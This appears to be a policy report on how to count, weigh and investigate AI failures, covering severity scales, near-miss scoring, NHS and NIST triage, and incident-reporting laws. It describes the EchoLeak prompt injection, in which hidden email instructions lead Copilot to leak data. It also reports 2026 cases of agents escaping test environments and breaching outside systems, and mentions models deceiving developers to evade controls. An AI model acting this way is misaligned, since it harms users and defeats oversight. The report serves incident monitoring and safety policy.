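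Anthropic still had the final say over which data to share. It edited or removed results covering about 3% to 4% of conversations in each study, mostly to avoid revealing how users had got around safeguards. It told the researchers why in each case. Though small, this share could include every case of a failure that occurs in 0.1% of conversations.

METR's investigation of the security incidents goes further because, according to Anthropic, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress ask Anthropic to commit to releasing METR's findings in full.

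Access to records would be most useful for estimating rates if the outside body also drew the sample. The company would give it a complete list of ID numbers for all its records, without any content. The outside body would check the length of the list against an independent total and choose numbers at random from both the flagged and unflagged records. Reviewers could read the chosen records on the company's premises and take away only the counts. The company would still control the conversations but could no longer influence which ones the reviewers saw.

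## How should severe and trivial failures be weighed, and which should be investigated?

An agent that misnames a file and one that wipes a hospital's records each add one failure to a count. To record the difference, somebody has to rate each failure's *severity*, the harm it did or could have done, on a stated scale. Organisations also use severity to decide which failures to investigate, but investigators often learn more from failures with less severe outcomes.

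### Severity scales and the people who apply them

Perset and Aranda use a short ladder. They divide harm that has happened into incidents, serious incidents and disasters, and they separate serious hazards from other hazards. (Reporting laws set their own thresholds for "serious".)

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* has a finer scale, with 13 kinds of harm, from physical injury to psychological harm, and five severity levels, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Ten of the 13 kinds come from a taxonomy by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* left severity to a future version, so the tracker's developers wrote the levels themselves.

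MIT uses a language model to rate every incident separately for each kind of harm. The AI Incident Database explained in 2025 that the developers don't claim a given level of financial loss is as bad as the same level of privacy harm. But MIT also lets users select incidents by their highest rating in any category, and anyone who counts the results treats the levels as equivalent.

The scale covers only reported harm from individual incidents, so it leaves out harm that builds up over many events, such as job losses. An incident with no reported physical harm gets a "negligible" physical rating, even if it nearly killed someone.

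Raters often disagree about severity. MIT's two human reviewers rated ten incidents for ten kinds of harm, and their agreement across these 100 ratings was 0.31, measured by kappa. Most incidents probably involve only one or two kinds of harm, so a few disagreements could have lowered the score considerably. Still, MIT describes the result as only "fair", even though the version of kappa it used penalises near misses between severity levels less than large disagreements.

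Models can match that standard without being accurate. Earlier spot checks suggested that the software's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two levels for about 20% of incidents.

Errors in the software's severity ratings matter most for severe incidents, because there are few of them. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 incidents on a list are severe. If the software wrongly rates just 2% of the other 980 as severe, it adds about 20 false cases, so about half of the incidents rated severe don't belong there. A list's editors can check 40 cases by hand, and should do so before publishing a trend in severe incidents. They would also need to check a sample of the lower-rated incidents for severe ones that the software missed.

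### Weights can reverse a trend

A severity index gives each level a weight and adds up the results. Abraham and colleagues tried this on the AIID's 75 self-driving incidents, whose raw count had tracked California's official collision record poorly.

| Rating | Weight | Incidents | Share of the weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 33 | 18% |
| Minor | 3 | 39 | 65% |
| Substantial | 10 | 3 | 17% |
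| Severe | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Since 96% of the incidents were negligible or minor, the index mostly reflects the choice between those two ratings. The index rose slightly over time (p = 0.078), while the team described the raw count as flat. The team suggests that incidents may be shifting towards greater impact. However, a different regression in the same appendix found that the raw count clearly rose too (p = 0.007), so weighting may not have revealed anything new.

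The ratings also fit crashes poorly, because they came from a field for impact on national security. Neither the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016 nor the fatal Uber crash of March 2018 was rated severe. Rating both as severe would add nearly 100 points to a total of 180. Both crashes happened in the first half of the series, so the correction would probably turn the slight rise into a slight fall.

Even with perfect ratings, the choice of weights can decide whether things appear to be getting better or worse:

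| | Year A | Year B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor events | 100 | 150 | +50 |
| Severe events | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Index if a severe event counts as 10 minor ones | 120 | 160 | Up by a third |
| Index if it counts as 50 | 200 | 200 | None |
| Index if it counts as 100 | 300 | 250 | Down by a sixth |

The choice of weight is a judgement about how many minor harms are as bad as one severe harm, so incident data cannot settle it. Two people could agree on every event and still disagree about which year was worse because they weigh severity differently.

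Publishing a separate rate for each level avoids that judgement. If agents made a million runs in each year, minor events rose from 100 to 150 per million runs and severe events fell from 2 to 1. Readers can then apply their own weights and see that the evidence is much stronger for the rise than for the fall. The rise in minor events is unlikely to be due to chance, but three severe events over two years can't be split more evenly than two and one, so the fall is almost no evidence of a real change.

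Another option is to count events at or above each level. The number of events that were at least minor then rises from 102 to 151, and the number that were severe falls from 2 to 1. Waymo's crash rates work roughly this way, since "any reported injury" includes serious injuries. With a five-level scale, this approach is less sensitive to some rating errors. If one rater calls an event severe and another calls it catastrophic, they still agree that it was at least severe.

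### Why averages can mislead

A few extreme events can account for most of the total harm. Suppose 999 AI-assisted frauds cost their victims $1,000 each and one costs a company $10 million. The total is about $11 million, and the large fraud accounts for 91% of it. The average loss is about $11,000, although no victim lost close to that amount.

An analyst who samples 100 of these frauds at random has a 90% chance of missing the large one and estimating the average at $1,000. In the other 10% of samples, the estimate is about $101,000. The analyst will almost never get an answer near the true average, and a typical sample gives no warning of this. The average can also stay at $1,000 for years and then jump elevenfold without any change in the underlying danger.

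Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of harmful chatbot conversations had this problem. Two AIID entries produced nearly all of the increase. For harms like these, the median describes a typical case better than the average does. Analysts can count losses above $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million to see whether large losses are becoming more common. The largest events are too rare for a reliable rate, so analysts should list and describe each one.

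### Do minor failures predict serious ones?

When severe events are too rare to measure, one option is to count minor ones and infer how often severe ones occur. The best-known version of this idea comes from Herbert Heinrich, who studied industrial accidents through insurance records. In the 1930s, he claimed that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. People usually draw this ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

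Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, separate two claims that later writers have drawn from Heinrich's work: that less severe events outnumber more severe ones in a triangular ratio, and that both have similar causes. If both claims held and the ratio were fixed, a company that halved its minor accidents could assume it had halved its major ones too.

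The evidence for a fixed ratio is weak. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports that the safety writer Fred Manuele noted that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions without explaining why. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* describes a later pyramid with a different ratio, with 600 unsafe acts and 30 near misses for every 10 minor injuries and 1 major injury. ISHN's *A new view of the great safety pyramid* quotes another critic, Rebbitt, who found that ratios vary widely between industries and even within companies. Rebbitt also argues that managing minor incidents reduces only those kinds of incidents.

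There is better evidence for a weaker claim, that minor events help predict deaths. Yorio and Moore used data from more than 25,000 sites and found, according to ISHN's *The safety triangle*, that less severe events at a mine helped predict a later death there. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) also found that less severe incidents could predict deaths in a following year, with significant caveats. Minor events can therefore help an inspector decide which mine to visit first. But preventing them might not prevent a proportionate number of deaths, because minor events and deaths may both result from something else, such as poor management.

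Whether minor failures share a cause with severe ones matters more than how many there are. Suppose an AI agent has 300 minor failures in a month. In 290 it formats a document badly, and in 10 it gets around an access restriction without doing damage. Suppose also that one in ten such workarounds eventually causes a serious breach. If the developer fixes every formatting problem, minor failures fall by 97%, but the risk of a breach stays the same. The 10 workarounds are worth tracking separately because a serious failure could start in the same way.

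### Scoring near misses by what could have happened

Airlines face a similar problem with near misses, which may do no damage at all. An aviation working group called ARMS developed a method for them known as *event risk classification*. An analyst asks what accident the event could most credibly have become, and how effective the remaining safeguards, or *barriers*, were at preventing it. The two answers give a score:

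| Most credible accident | Effective barriers | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 50 | 102 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Major | 10 | 21 | 100 | 500 |
| Minor | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how this could work for AI. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how an attacker could use hidden instructions in an email to make Copilot reveal confidential data, without the user clicking on anything. Security researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it.

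The flaw itself was a hazard. A near miss would occur if a law firm received such an email, Copilot collected client files and tried to send them out, and a firewall rule written for another purpose blocked the connection. The credible outcome would be a major leak, and the only remaining barrier would have worked by luck, so an analyst could reasonably rate the barriers "minimal" and score the event 100. If the firm's email filter had instead removed the message before Copilot read it, with the firewall rule still in place as a further barrier, the analyst might rate the barriers "limited" and score the event 21.

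No data leaves the firm in either case, so a scale based on actual harm would rate both as negligible. The first event's higher score means the firm should investigate it sooner.

The method has two weaknesses for AI. Analysts who disagree about harm that has already happened will probably disagree more about harm that might have. Attackers can keep trying until they get past a barrier, so a barrier that reliably stops accidental failures may deserve a much lower rating against deliberate attacks. Companies should use the scores to rank events for investigation but should not add them up to measure a trend. Adding them up would weight each event by its score, so one new event scoring 2,500 would cancel out the disappearance of 1,250 events scoring 2.

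### How England's health service stopped investigating by severity

Staff in England's National Health Service (NHS) report more than 2 million patient safety events a year. From 2010, national policy required local NHS organisations, called trusts, to investigate every "serious incident", defined mainly by how bad the outcome was. Most investigation reports were due within 60 working days.

For *Closing investigations* (2025), Mesinioti, Macrae and colleagues interviewed 49 staff at six trusts about that policy. One described 44 reports on pressure ulcers in one year, which often identified the same five or six contributing factors. Another said the criteria could miss subtler signs, such as a ward that suddenly had 30 falls in a month. Staff often investigated on top of their normal jobs and had little time left to make the changes they recommended.

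The team argues that severity is a poor trigger for investigation because it depends heavily on chance. The same drug error may kill one patient and leave another unharmed. Staff may have been more willing to criticise the policy because the NHS was replacing it when they were interviewed, but the 44 repeated reports are a concrete example of wasted effort.

The replacement, launched in 2022, is called the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework. NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022) tells trusts to choose cases mainly for what they can learn:

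- If staff don't understand the causes and little improvement work is under way, a trust should consider investigating or using a quicker review.
- If earlier investigations have already explained the problem, the trust should put its effort into fixing it.
- If an event reveals an unexpected risk, the trust should consider a response even if its plan doesn't mention that kind of event.

Some outcomes still require a full investigation, including deaths that were more likely than not due to problems in care. Each trust publishes a plan for choosing what else to investigate and reviews it every 12 to 18 months.

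#### Did the change help?

Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, compared investigations at one mental health trust before and after the change. The number of investigations per year fell from 28 to 7. The team graded all seven new reports and seven randomly chosen old ones, and the average quality score rose from 1.09 to 1.73 out of 2. Investigators also involved patients and families much more after the change.

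The grading tool favours the new approach because its designers wrote it for that approach. The recommendations also improved less than the reports did. In the new reports, 89% of recommendations were of the weakest kind, such as updating a policy or reminding staff to follow one, compared with 82% before. The new reports contained more recommendations, about 19 each instead of 8.

All seven new investigations concerned homicides or non-accidental deaths, whereas the sample of older ones also included a medication error and a case of aggression. Although the trust had more freedom to choose, it fully investigated only the most severe outcomes. It may have handled other cases through shorter reviews. *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*, a 2025 review by England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, found that trusts now use a structured team discussion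 for many incidents they would once have investigated.

HSSIB found that staff welcomed the framework but that some trusts had not paid for dedicated investigators. Coroners' expectations also influenced what trusts chose to do. The review drew on interviews with HSSIB's own investigators and teachers, so its evidence about the trusts is second-hand. It called for practical guidance on choosing a response, which suggests that deciding by what can be learned is harder than applying a harm threshold. Neither evaluation shows whether patients became safer.

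Freedom to choose which incidents to investigate also makes it easier to avoid embarrassing ones. The charity Patient Safety Learning has recommended a national standard for judging trusts' plans and asked the government to consider independent reviews of those plans. An AI company that chose its own investigations would need similar checks. It could publish its selection rules in advance and let an outside body see the cases it decided not to investigate.

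### How the vulnerability database chose its priorities

The US National Vulnerability Database, run by the standards agency NIST, had a sharper rise in volume. It covers publicly known software security flaws, each with an identifier called a CVE. NIST used to aim to analyse every flaw, adding details such as a severity score and the affected products.

Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). Staff analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still could not clear a backlog that dated from early 2024. Since 15 April 2026 NIST has given priority to three groups, which Security Boulevard's *NIST to Stop Rating Non-Priority Flaws Due to Volume Increase* (2026) describes:

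- flaws that attackers are known to have exploited
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in software that a 2021 executive order classes as critical

All other flaws stay on the list with the label "lowest priority". NIST also moved the backlog of flaws published before March 2026 into an unscheduled category, and it no longer routinely adds its own severity score if the submitter has provided one.

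These criteria are based on whether attackers are using a flaw and where a successful attack would matter most. They are quick to apply because nobody has to rate the flaw's severity first. NIST acknowledges that they may miss some high-impact flaws, so users can email to request an analysis, but this helps only if someone outside NIST has already noticed the danger.

A database of AI incidents could separate listing from analysis. Editors would briefly record every eligible event but analyze only selected cases in detail, so a change in priorities wouldn't alter the count. They might prioritize failures that are still happening or that involve widely used agents with access to money or medical records.

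### What investigators need from an AI company

News articles rarely contain enough information to explain why an agent failed. Ezell and colleagues look for causes in the system's design, in the circumstances of the task and in how the agent processed information and acted on it. To distinguish between them, investigators need several kinds of records:

| What investigators want to know | Records they need |
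|---|---|
| What information did the agent receive, and what did it do? | Full instructions, web pages or emails it read, written reasoning, actions and times |
| Had a recent change caused the problem? | Exact model and system version, change logs, training information and settings |
| What could the agent reach? | Its tools and permissions, their state before and after, and any error messages |
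| Does the failure happen again? | The original inputs and access to the same version of the system |

Public advisories on EchoLeak described the attack but left its cause uncertain. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's request, or distinguished them and complied anyway. Those faults could need different fixes, and without the logs outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft's patch addressed the right one. Even a complete log may not show which fault occurred, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached a decision.

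These records can disappear before anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Some business customers have agreements under which the company stores nothing. The AIID's reports on self-driving cars appeared an average of 170 days after the event. Some very late reports pull that average up, and the delay model that Abraham and colleagues fitted implies a median of about 17 days. An investigator who learned about an agent's failure from the news might arrive in time, but after a 170-day delay, logs kept for 30 days would have been gone for months.

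Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where failures are more likely or more serious, such as when agents make purchases or help with financial decisions. Complete logs contain private information, so they propose putting redacted versions in incident reports and giving investigators fuller access on request. A company could also preserve the logs automatically whenever a user reports a failure or a monitor raises an alarm, and decide later whether to investigate.

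### Why some minor cases should be chosen at random

Any selection rule reflects what its designers already believe is dangerous. If investigators never look at low-priority cases, they can't discover that the rule is wrong. *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, a study of health staff in Australia and elsewhere, found concern that reviews of serious harm were using most of the resources for patient safety, leaving fewer for near misses and less harmful incidents.

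Investigating a small random sample helps to correct this. Suppose a company has 10,000 low-priority agent failures in a year and fully investigates 100 of them at random. If it finds that only one weak safeguard prevented serious harm in three of them, it can estimate that about 300 of the 10,000 were similar, with a plausible range of roughly 60 to 850.

The range is wide, but even its lower end would mean the selection rule had missed dozens of dangerous failures. The company could also add any feature the three cases share, such as an unusual tool, to its rule. If the 100 investigations found nothing serious, up to about 300 dangerous cases could remain, so the company should keep drawing a new sample each year. It could reserve a fixed share of its investigators' time for this work, because urgent cases would otherwise always take priority.

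## What do reporting laws collect, and what do they leave out?

AI companies hold most of the records that would show how often their systems fail, and several governments now require them to report the worst failures. These reports can reveal events that no journalist would hear about. But none of the rules compared here requires companies to report how much people use their systems, so even if every company complied fully, nobody could calculate a failure rate from the reports alone.

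### Who has to report what

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Usage reported? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No | No duty to publish |
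| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | No | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's | 72 hours | No | A yearly report from a state office |
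| US order on automated-vehicle crashes | Makers and operators of the vehicles | A crash with the system in use shortly before impact | 5 days if serious; monthly for lesser driverless crashes | No | Data on each crash, partly redacted |

High-risk systems include software for hiring or credit decisions, while systemic-risk models are the most capable general-purpose ones. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, providers of those models can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. The code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed limits of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm.

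California's trigger is much narrower. SB 53 covers four kinds of event:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that define it) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

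The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so an equally capable model that needed less computing falls outside it.

California's SB 53 exempts individual incident reports from the state's public-records law, but from 2027 the state's emergency services office must send the legislature and governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Mengesha and colleagues write that the California and New York laws contain no public disclosure requirement, which is true of individual reports but doesn't account for California's summary.

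### When the European duties begin

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but sources disagree about when Article 73 takes effect. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones only three sections of the Act's third chapter. Articles 72 and 73 are in the ninth chapter, so they formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* gives the same date.

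Latvia's central bank (bank.lv) instead dates the duty to report serious incidents to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The later dates are probably right in practice, because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems and the EU has postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. A lack of Article 73 reports in 2026 would therefore not be a sign that high-risk AI is safe.

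### Monitoring without a method

Article 73 serves partly as an early-warning system. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), reports are meant to help authorities notice harmful patterns. But without usage figures, an authority that notices a pattern in serious cases can't calculate its rate.

A different duty, set out in the European Commission's *Article 72*, could supply the missing figures. It requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. A company that did this well would know how many decisions its software made and what share were wrong.

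But the law doesn't require those two numbers. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither Article 72 nor the similar monitoring measure in the code of practice specifies how to analyse the data. One provider of hiring software might count complaints, while another might recheck a random sample of rejected applicants. Only the second could estimate an error rate, and nobody could compare their results.

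A compulsory template might have fixed this, but the July 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to impose one. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The stated reason is to let companies fit monitoring to their own organisation. This is sensible for a company trying to improve one product, but it makes results harder to combine across an industry. Article 72 also exempts the sensitive operational data of police forces that use AI. Those data would include much of what researchers need to estimate how often facial recognition leads to a wrongful arrest.

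The EU could get some exposure data without a new law. The amendment gives the Commission's AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over systems whose provider also built the underlying model. Under an older EU product safety regulation, such an authority can ask how many units of a product are on the market. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent would be the number of users or conversations, although a company might dispute that reading.

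### How a new threshold breaks a trend

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required crash reports since 2021 for driverless cars and for cars using driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human supervises. Manufacturers originally had to report a driver-assistance crash if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag, or left a vehicle needing a tow. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 removed the tow criterion, so a driver-assistance crash that wrecks a car's wheel but meets none of the other criteria no longer has to be reported.

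Suppose that use of one company's driver assistance grows by 20% after the change and its cars crash exactly as often per mile as before:

| | Six months before | Six months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles with the system on | 500 million | 600 million | +20% |
| Crashes that meet the new rule | 200 | 240 | +20% |
| Crashes that only needed a tow | 100 | 120 | +20% |
| Crashes reported | 300 | 240 | −20% |
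| Reported crashes per million miles | 0.6 | 0.4 | −33% |

Because the definition of a reportable crash has changed, reported crashes fall by a fifth even though actual crashes rise by a fifth. Dividing by mileage doesn't correct the error, even with good mileage data. The crash rate appears to fall by a third when it hasn't changed.

An analyst can repair this series by applying the new rule to the old reports, if they contain enough detail. Leaving out the 100 tow-only crashes gives 200 crashes before the change and 240 after, or 0.4 per million miles in both periods. This works only because the new rule is narrower. If NHTSA brought the tow criterion back in 2028, no one could recover the tow-only crashes that companies had left out in the meantime. A regulator changing a threshold can avoid this problem by collecting reports under both rules for a year, or by still collecting a random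 sample of the cases the new rule excludes.

The amendment also extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five. That shouldn't affect yearly totals, but the most recent week will show fewer crashes than it would have under the old deadline.

Companies can also use a loosely worded threshold to avoid reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes US state laws that excused companies from reporting a data breach if the stolen data were encrypted. Companies then didn't report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%, possibly because companies took more care once they had to report such thefts.

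### What the incidents of 2026 tested

All these deadlines depend on a company knowing about an incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* makes this point about an incident from January 2026 that Anthropic discovered only in August. Under a 15-day rule that runs from discovery, a company could report such an incident seven months after it happened and still meet the deadline, and a company that never searched its transcripts would have nothing to report.

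The same article says that OpenAI asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls. This requirement would apply even if nobody was harmed, so it would cover near misses that California's SB 53 does not. For example, an agent that breaks into another company's servers without injuring anyone would probably not count as a loss of control under SB 53, because that category requires death or injury.

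If the rule covered failed attempts, or escapes from one part of a test environment to another, it could require a separate notice for each of the tens of thousands of episodes that Mills reported. To limit the volume, Congress could ask for immediate notice only when a model reaches a system outside the company, and for a quarterly total of the rest along with the number of runs. OpenAI's request also wouldn't ensure that incidents are discovered. According to The Next Web, researchers later said that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed.

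European officials have begun questioning companies about incidents instead of only waiting for reports. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. One of OpenAI's agents had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), citing a Bloomberg story, reports that by December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3%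 of yearly sales.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before their release, and some of the models involved were at that stage. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use. If such models are exempt, European incident counts will omit pre-release testing, where several of the most serious known agent incidents have happened.

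### Wei and Heim's seven choices

To find out what makes reporting systems work, Wei and Heim reviewed nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power, pesticides and rail. They identify seven choices that the designers of any system have to make:

| Choice | Options | What the rules above mostly do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable | Lean towards accountability |
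| Who reports to whom | Companies, staff, users or third parties, to a regulator or another body | Companies report to government |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Mix safety and security; the EU adds rights |
| How far the danger has gone | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or harm | Mostly require harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | The government knows which company reported |
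| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Mostly regulatory action |

Whether a reporting system is meant for learning or accountability constrains many of its other design choices. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely pursue both, because the threat of a fine discourages people from volunteering what went wrong. They suggest separate systems for the two goals, as in aviation, where pilots send confidential reports to NASA rather than to their regulator. But when US railways set up a similar programme, also under NASA, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers, who compete fiercely and already withhold technical details, would be much more willing to take part.

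Laws that require reports only when harm has occurred leave out most of the incidents a company could learn from. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none.

Relying on companies to report has a similar drawback. In a European survey, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. If AI users behave the same way, most complaints will go to the business whose app they use. That business may not be the model's developer and may have no legal duty to pass the complaints on.

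### Should companies have to report usage and accept random audits?

The public can't calculate an incident rate from the reports these laws collect unless a company chooses to publish its usage. A law could fix this by requiring companies to include usage totals with every set of incident reports. A random audit would also provide an estimate of how many failures the company had missed.

Companies can reasonably object to the extra work. EU lawmakers decided in 2026 that the AI Act already imposed a heavier burden than they had expected, and Wei and Heim count at least 45 cyber-incident reporting requirements across 22 US federal agencies, some of them duplicates. Reporting usage totals should add little work, since companies already meter use to bill customers. Audits take more work. Reading 5,000 records at five minutes each takes about 420 hours, or ten weeks of one person's time, which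 a large developer can easily afford but a start-up may not be able to.

A single total isn't enough, though, because a company could lower its apparent rate by adding millions of harmless recipe questions to the denominator. Regulators would need separate totals for chatbots, coding agents and other products. Those figures are commercially sensitive, and competitors can sometimes calculate them from a published rate. If a company has 10 known incidents and the regulator announces a rate of 2 per million runs, competitors can work out that it had 5 million runs. Combining several companies' figures hides less when only a few developers have to report.

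This is a reason to be careful about publishing the data, but a weak reason not to collect it. Article 55 already requires the authorities to keep trade secrets confidential, so a regulator could calculate rates privately and publish only ranges or whether the rates are rising or falling. Other laws require more openness. California publishes each company's test mileage for self-driving cars, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish their European user numbers at least every six months.

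Liability is harder to deal with. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. They also cite evidence that firms sometimes keep fewer records for fear of lawsuits. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That statement may not stop an injured person from seeking the report as evidence.

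Audits could strengthen the incentive to keep fewer records, since a company can't fail an audit of logs it never kept, so a legislature would have to set a minimum period for keeping logs. The AI Office can already order companies under its supervision to retain data it needs to check compliance. Audits would also make comparisons fairer to companies that look for their own failures. Today, a developer that scans hundreds of millions of transcripts and reports what it finds looks worse than one that scans none.

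Reporting the total number of runs reveals nothing about anyone's conversations, so privacy is an objection only to audits. A regulator could limit the intrusion by first auditing tests and internal agent runs, which contain fewer customers' secrets and produced the incidents that Europe is now examining.

The case for requiring usage totals is therefore much stronger than the case for auditing every company. Lawmakers could require totals from every company that already has to report serious incidents, but require audits only of the largest developers. They could also promise not to fine a company for a failure that auditors found first, provided the company fixed it. That would make developers less afraid of being audited, but it would also excuse some who should have found the failure themselves.

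## Which signs of rising risk survive at high volume?

Suppose that over the next year people use AI agents ten times as much, newspapers cover the agents' failures more closely and companies install better monitors. Almost every count of failures would rise, even if the agents were no more dangerous. At high volume, a sign of rising risk is useful only if it could still show whether the agents had become more dangerous in such a year.

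Few signs of rising risk stay reliable at high volume without conditions. The best guides to a trend are the failure rate in a random sample and the return of a failure after a fix. The first case of a new mechanism and the worst harm so far mainly show what is possible. The other signs help people decide what to investigate or which safeguards to repair.

| Sign | Data needed | What could fake it | Does it survive? | Tried on AI? |
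|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in a fixed-size random sample | Complete logs and consistent reviewers | Stricter grading, or a different mix of uses | Yes, if reviewers also regrade old records | Single estimates from real use; alarms only in experiments |
| One failure type's share of a system's reports | Many reports that name the product and version | Publicity about that failure in that product | Partly | Apparently not; routine for medicines |
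| First case of a new mechanism | A searchable archive of earlier cases | A new name for an old failure | As proof that it can happen, not as a trend | Case by case |
| Worst severity seen | Verified harm on a fixed scale | Growth in use alone | As proof that it can happen, not as a trend | Case by case |
| Near misses stopped only by luck or outsiders | A record of what stopped each event | A better search for lucky escapes | Partly, as a share of all near misses | A few cases; aviation has a scoring method |
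| Time from event to detection | Dates of the event, discovery and notice | A first search through old logs | Partly | A few cases |
| Many cases from one cause | Investigated causes | More use of one product | Partly, in samples of equal size | A few cases |
| Recurrence after a claimed fix | The date and scope of the fix, and event dates | Late reports of old events | Yes, with enough comparable use | Re-runs of Claude models |

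### Finding a small rise in a random sample

Suppose a company reviews 10,000 random conversations every month and normally finds 20 failures. Neither growth in use nor publicity changes that number directly, although both may bring in new users who ask for different things.

A *control chart* plots the monthly count and marks the range that chance normally produces. If failures occur independently, the standard deviation of the count is about the square root of its average, so a baseline of 20 a month has a standard deviation of about 4.5. The usual upper limit is three standard deviations ("three sigma") above the baseline. Here that limit is 20 + 3 × 4.5, or about 33.

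This rule produces few false alarms. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives an average of one false alarm per 370 observations for a standard chart with both an upper and a lower limit. In this example, a monthly count would exceed the upper limit by chance about once in 31 years. But the chart is slow to detect a modest change. If the true average rose from 20 to 25, a count above 33 would take 20 months to appear on average.

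Suppose the next five counts are 24, 27, 25, 28 and 26. None reaches 33, but they total 130 failures when the company expected 100. Chance alone would produce a total that high only about 0.2% of the time.

A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, detects this pattern by adding up excesses that are too small to matter alone. Each month, the company adds the new count to the running sum and subtracts a fixed *reference value*. If the result is negative, it resets the sum to zero.

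| Month | Failures | Failures minus 22.4 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 27 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 25 | 2.6 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 28 | 5.6 | 14.4 |
| 5 | 26 | 3.6 | 18.0 |

The reference value depends on the size of rise the company wants to catch. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends a value halfway between the normal level and the higher one. For counts like these, the exact value for a rise from 20 to 25 is (25 − 20) ÷ ln(25 ÷ 20), or 22.4. The sum then falls by 2.4 in a typical month and keeps returning to zero while the average stays at 20, but rises by about 2.6 a month if the average reaches 25.

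### Setting the alarm level

The company also has to decide how high the sum may climb before someone investigates. It starts from the number of false alarms it can tolerate and works back to the alarm level that produces them. These are approximate figures for the example:

| Alarm level | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a rise to 25 | Result for the five counts |
|---|---|---|---|
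| 10 | 4 years | 4 months | Alarm in month 4 |
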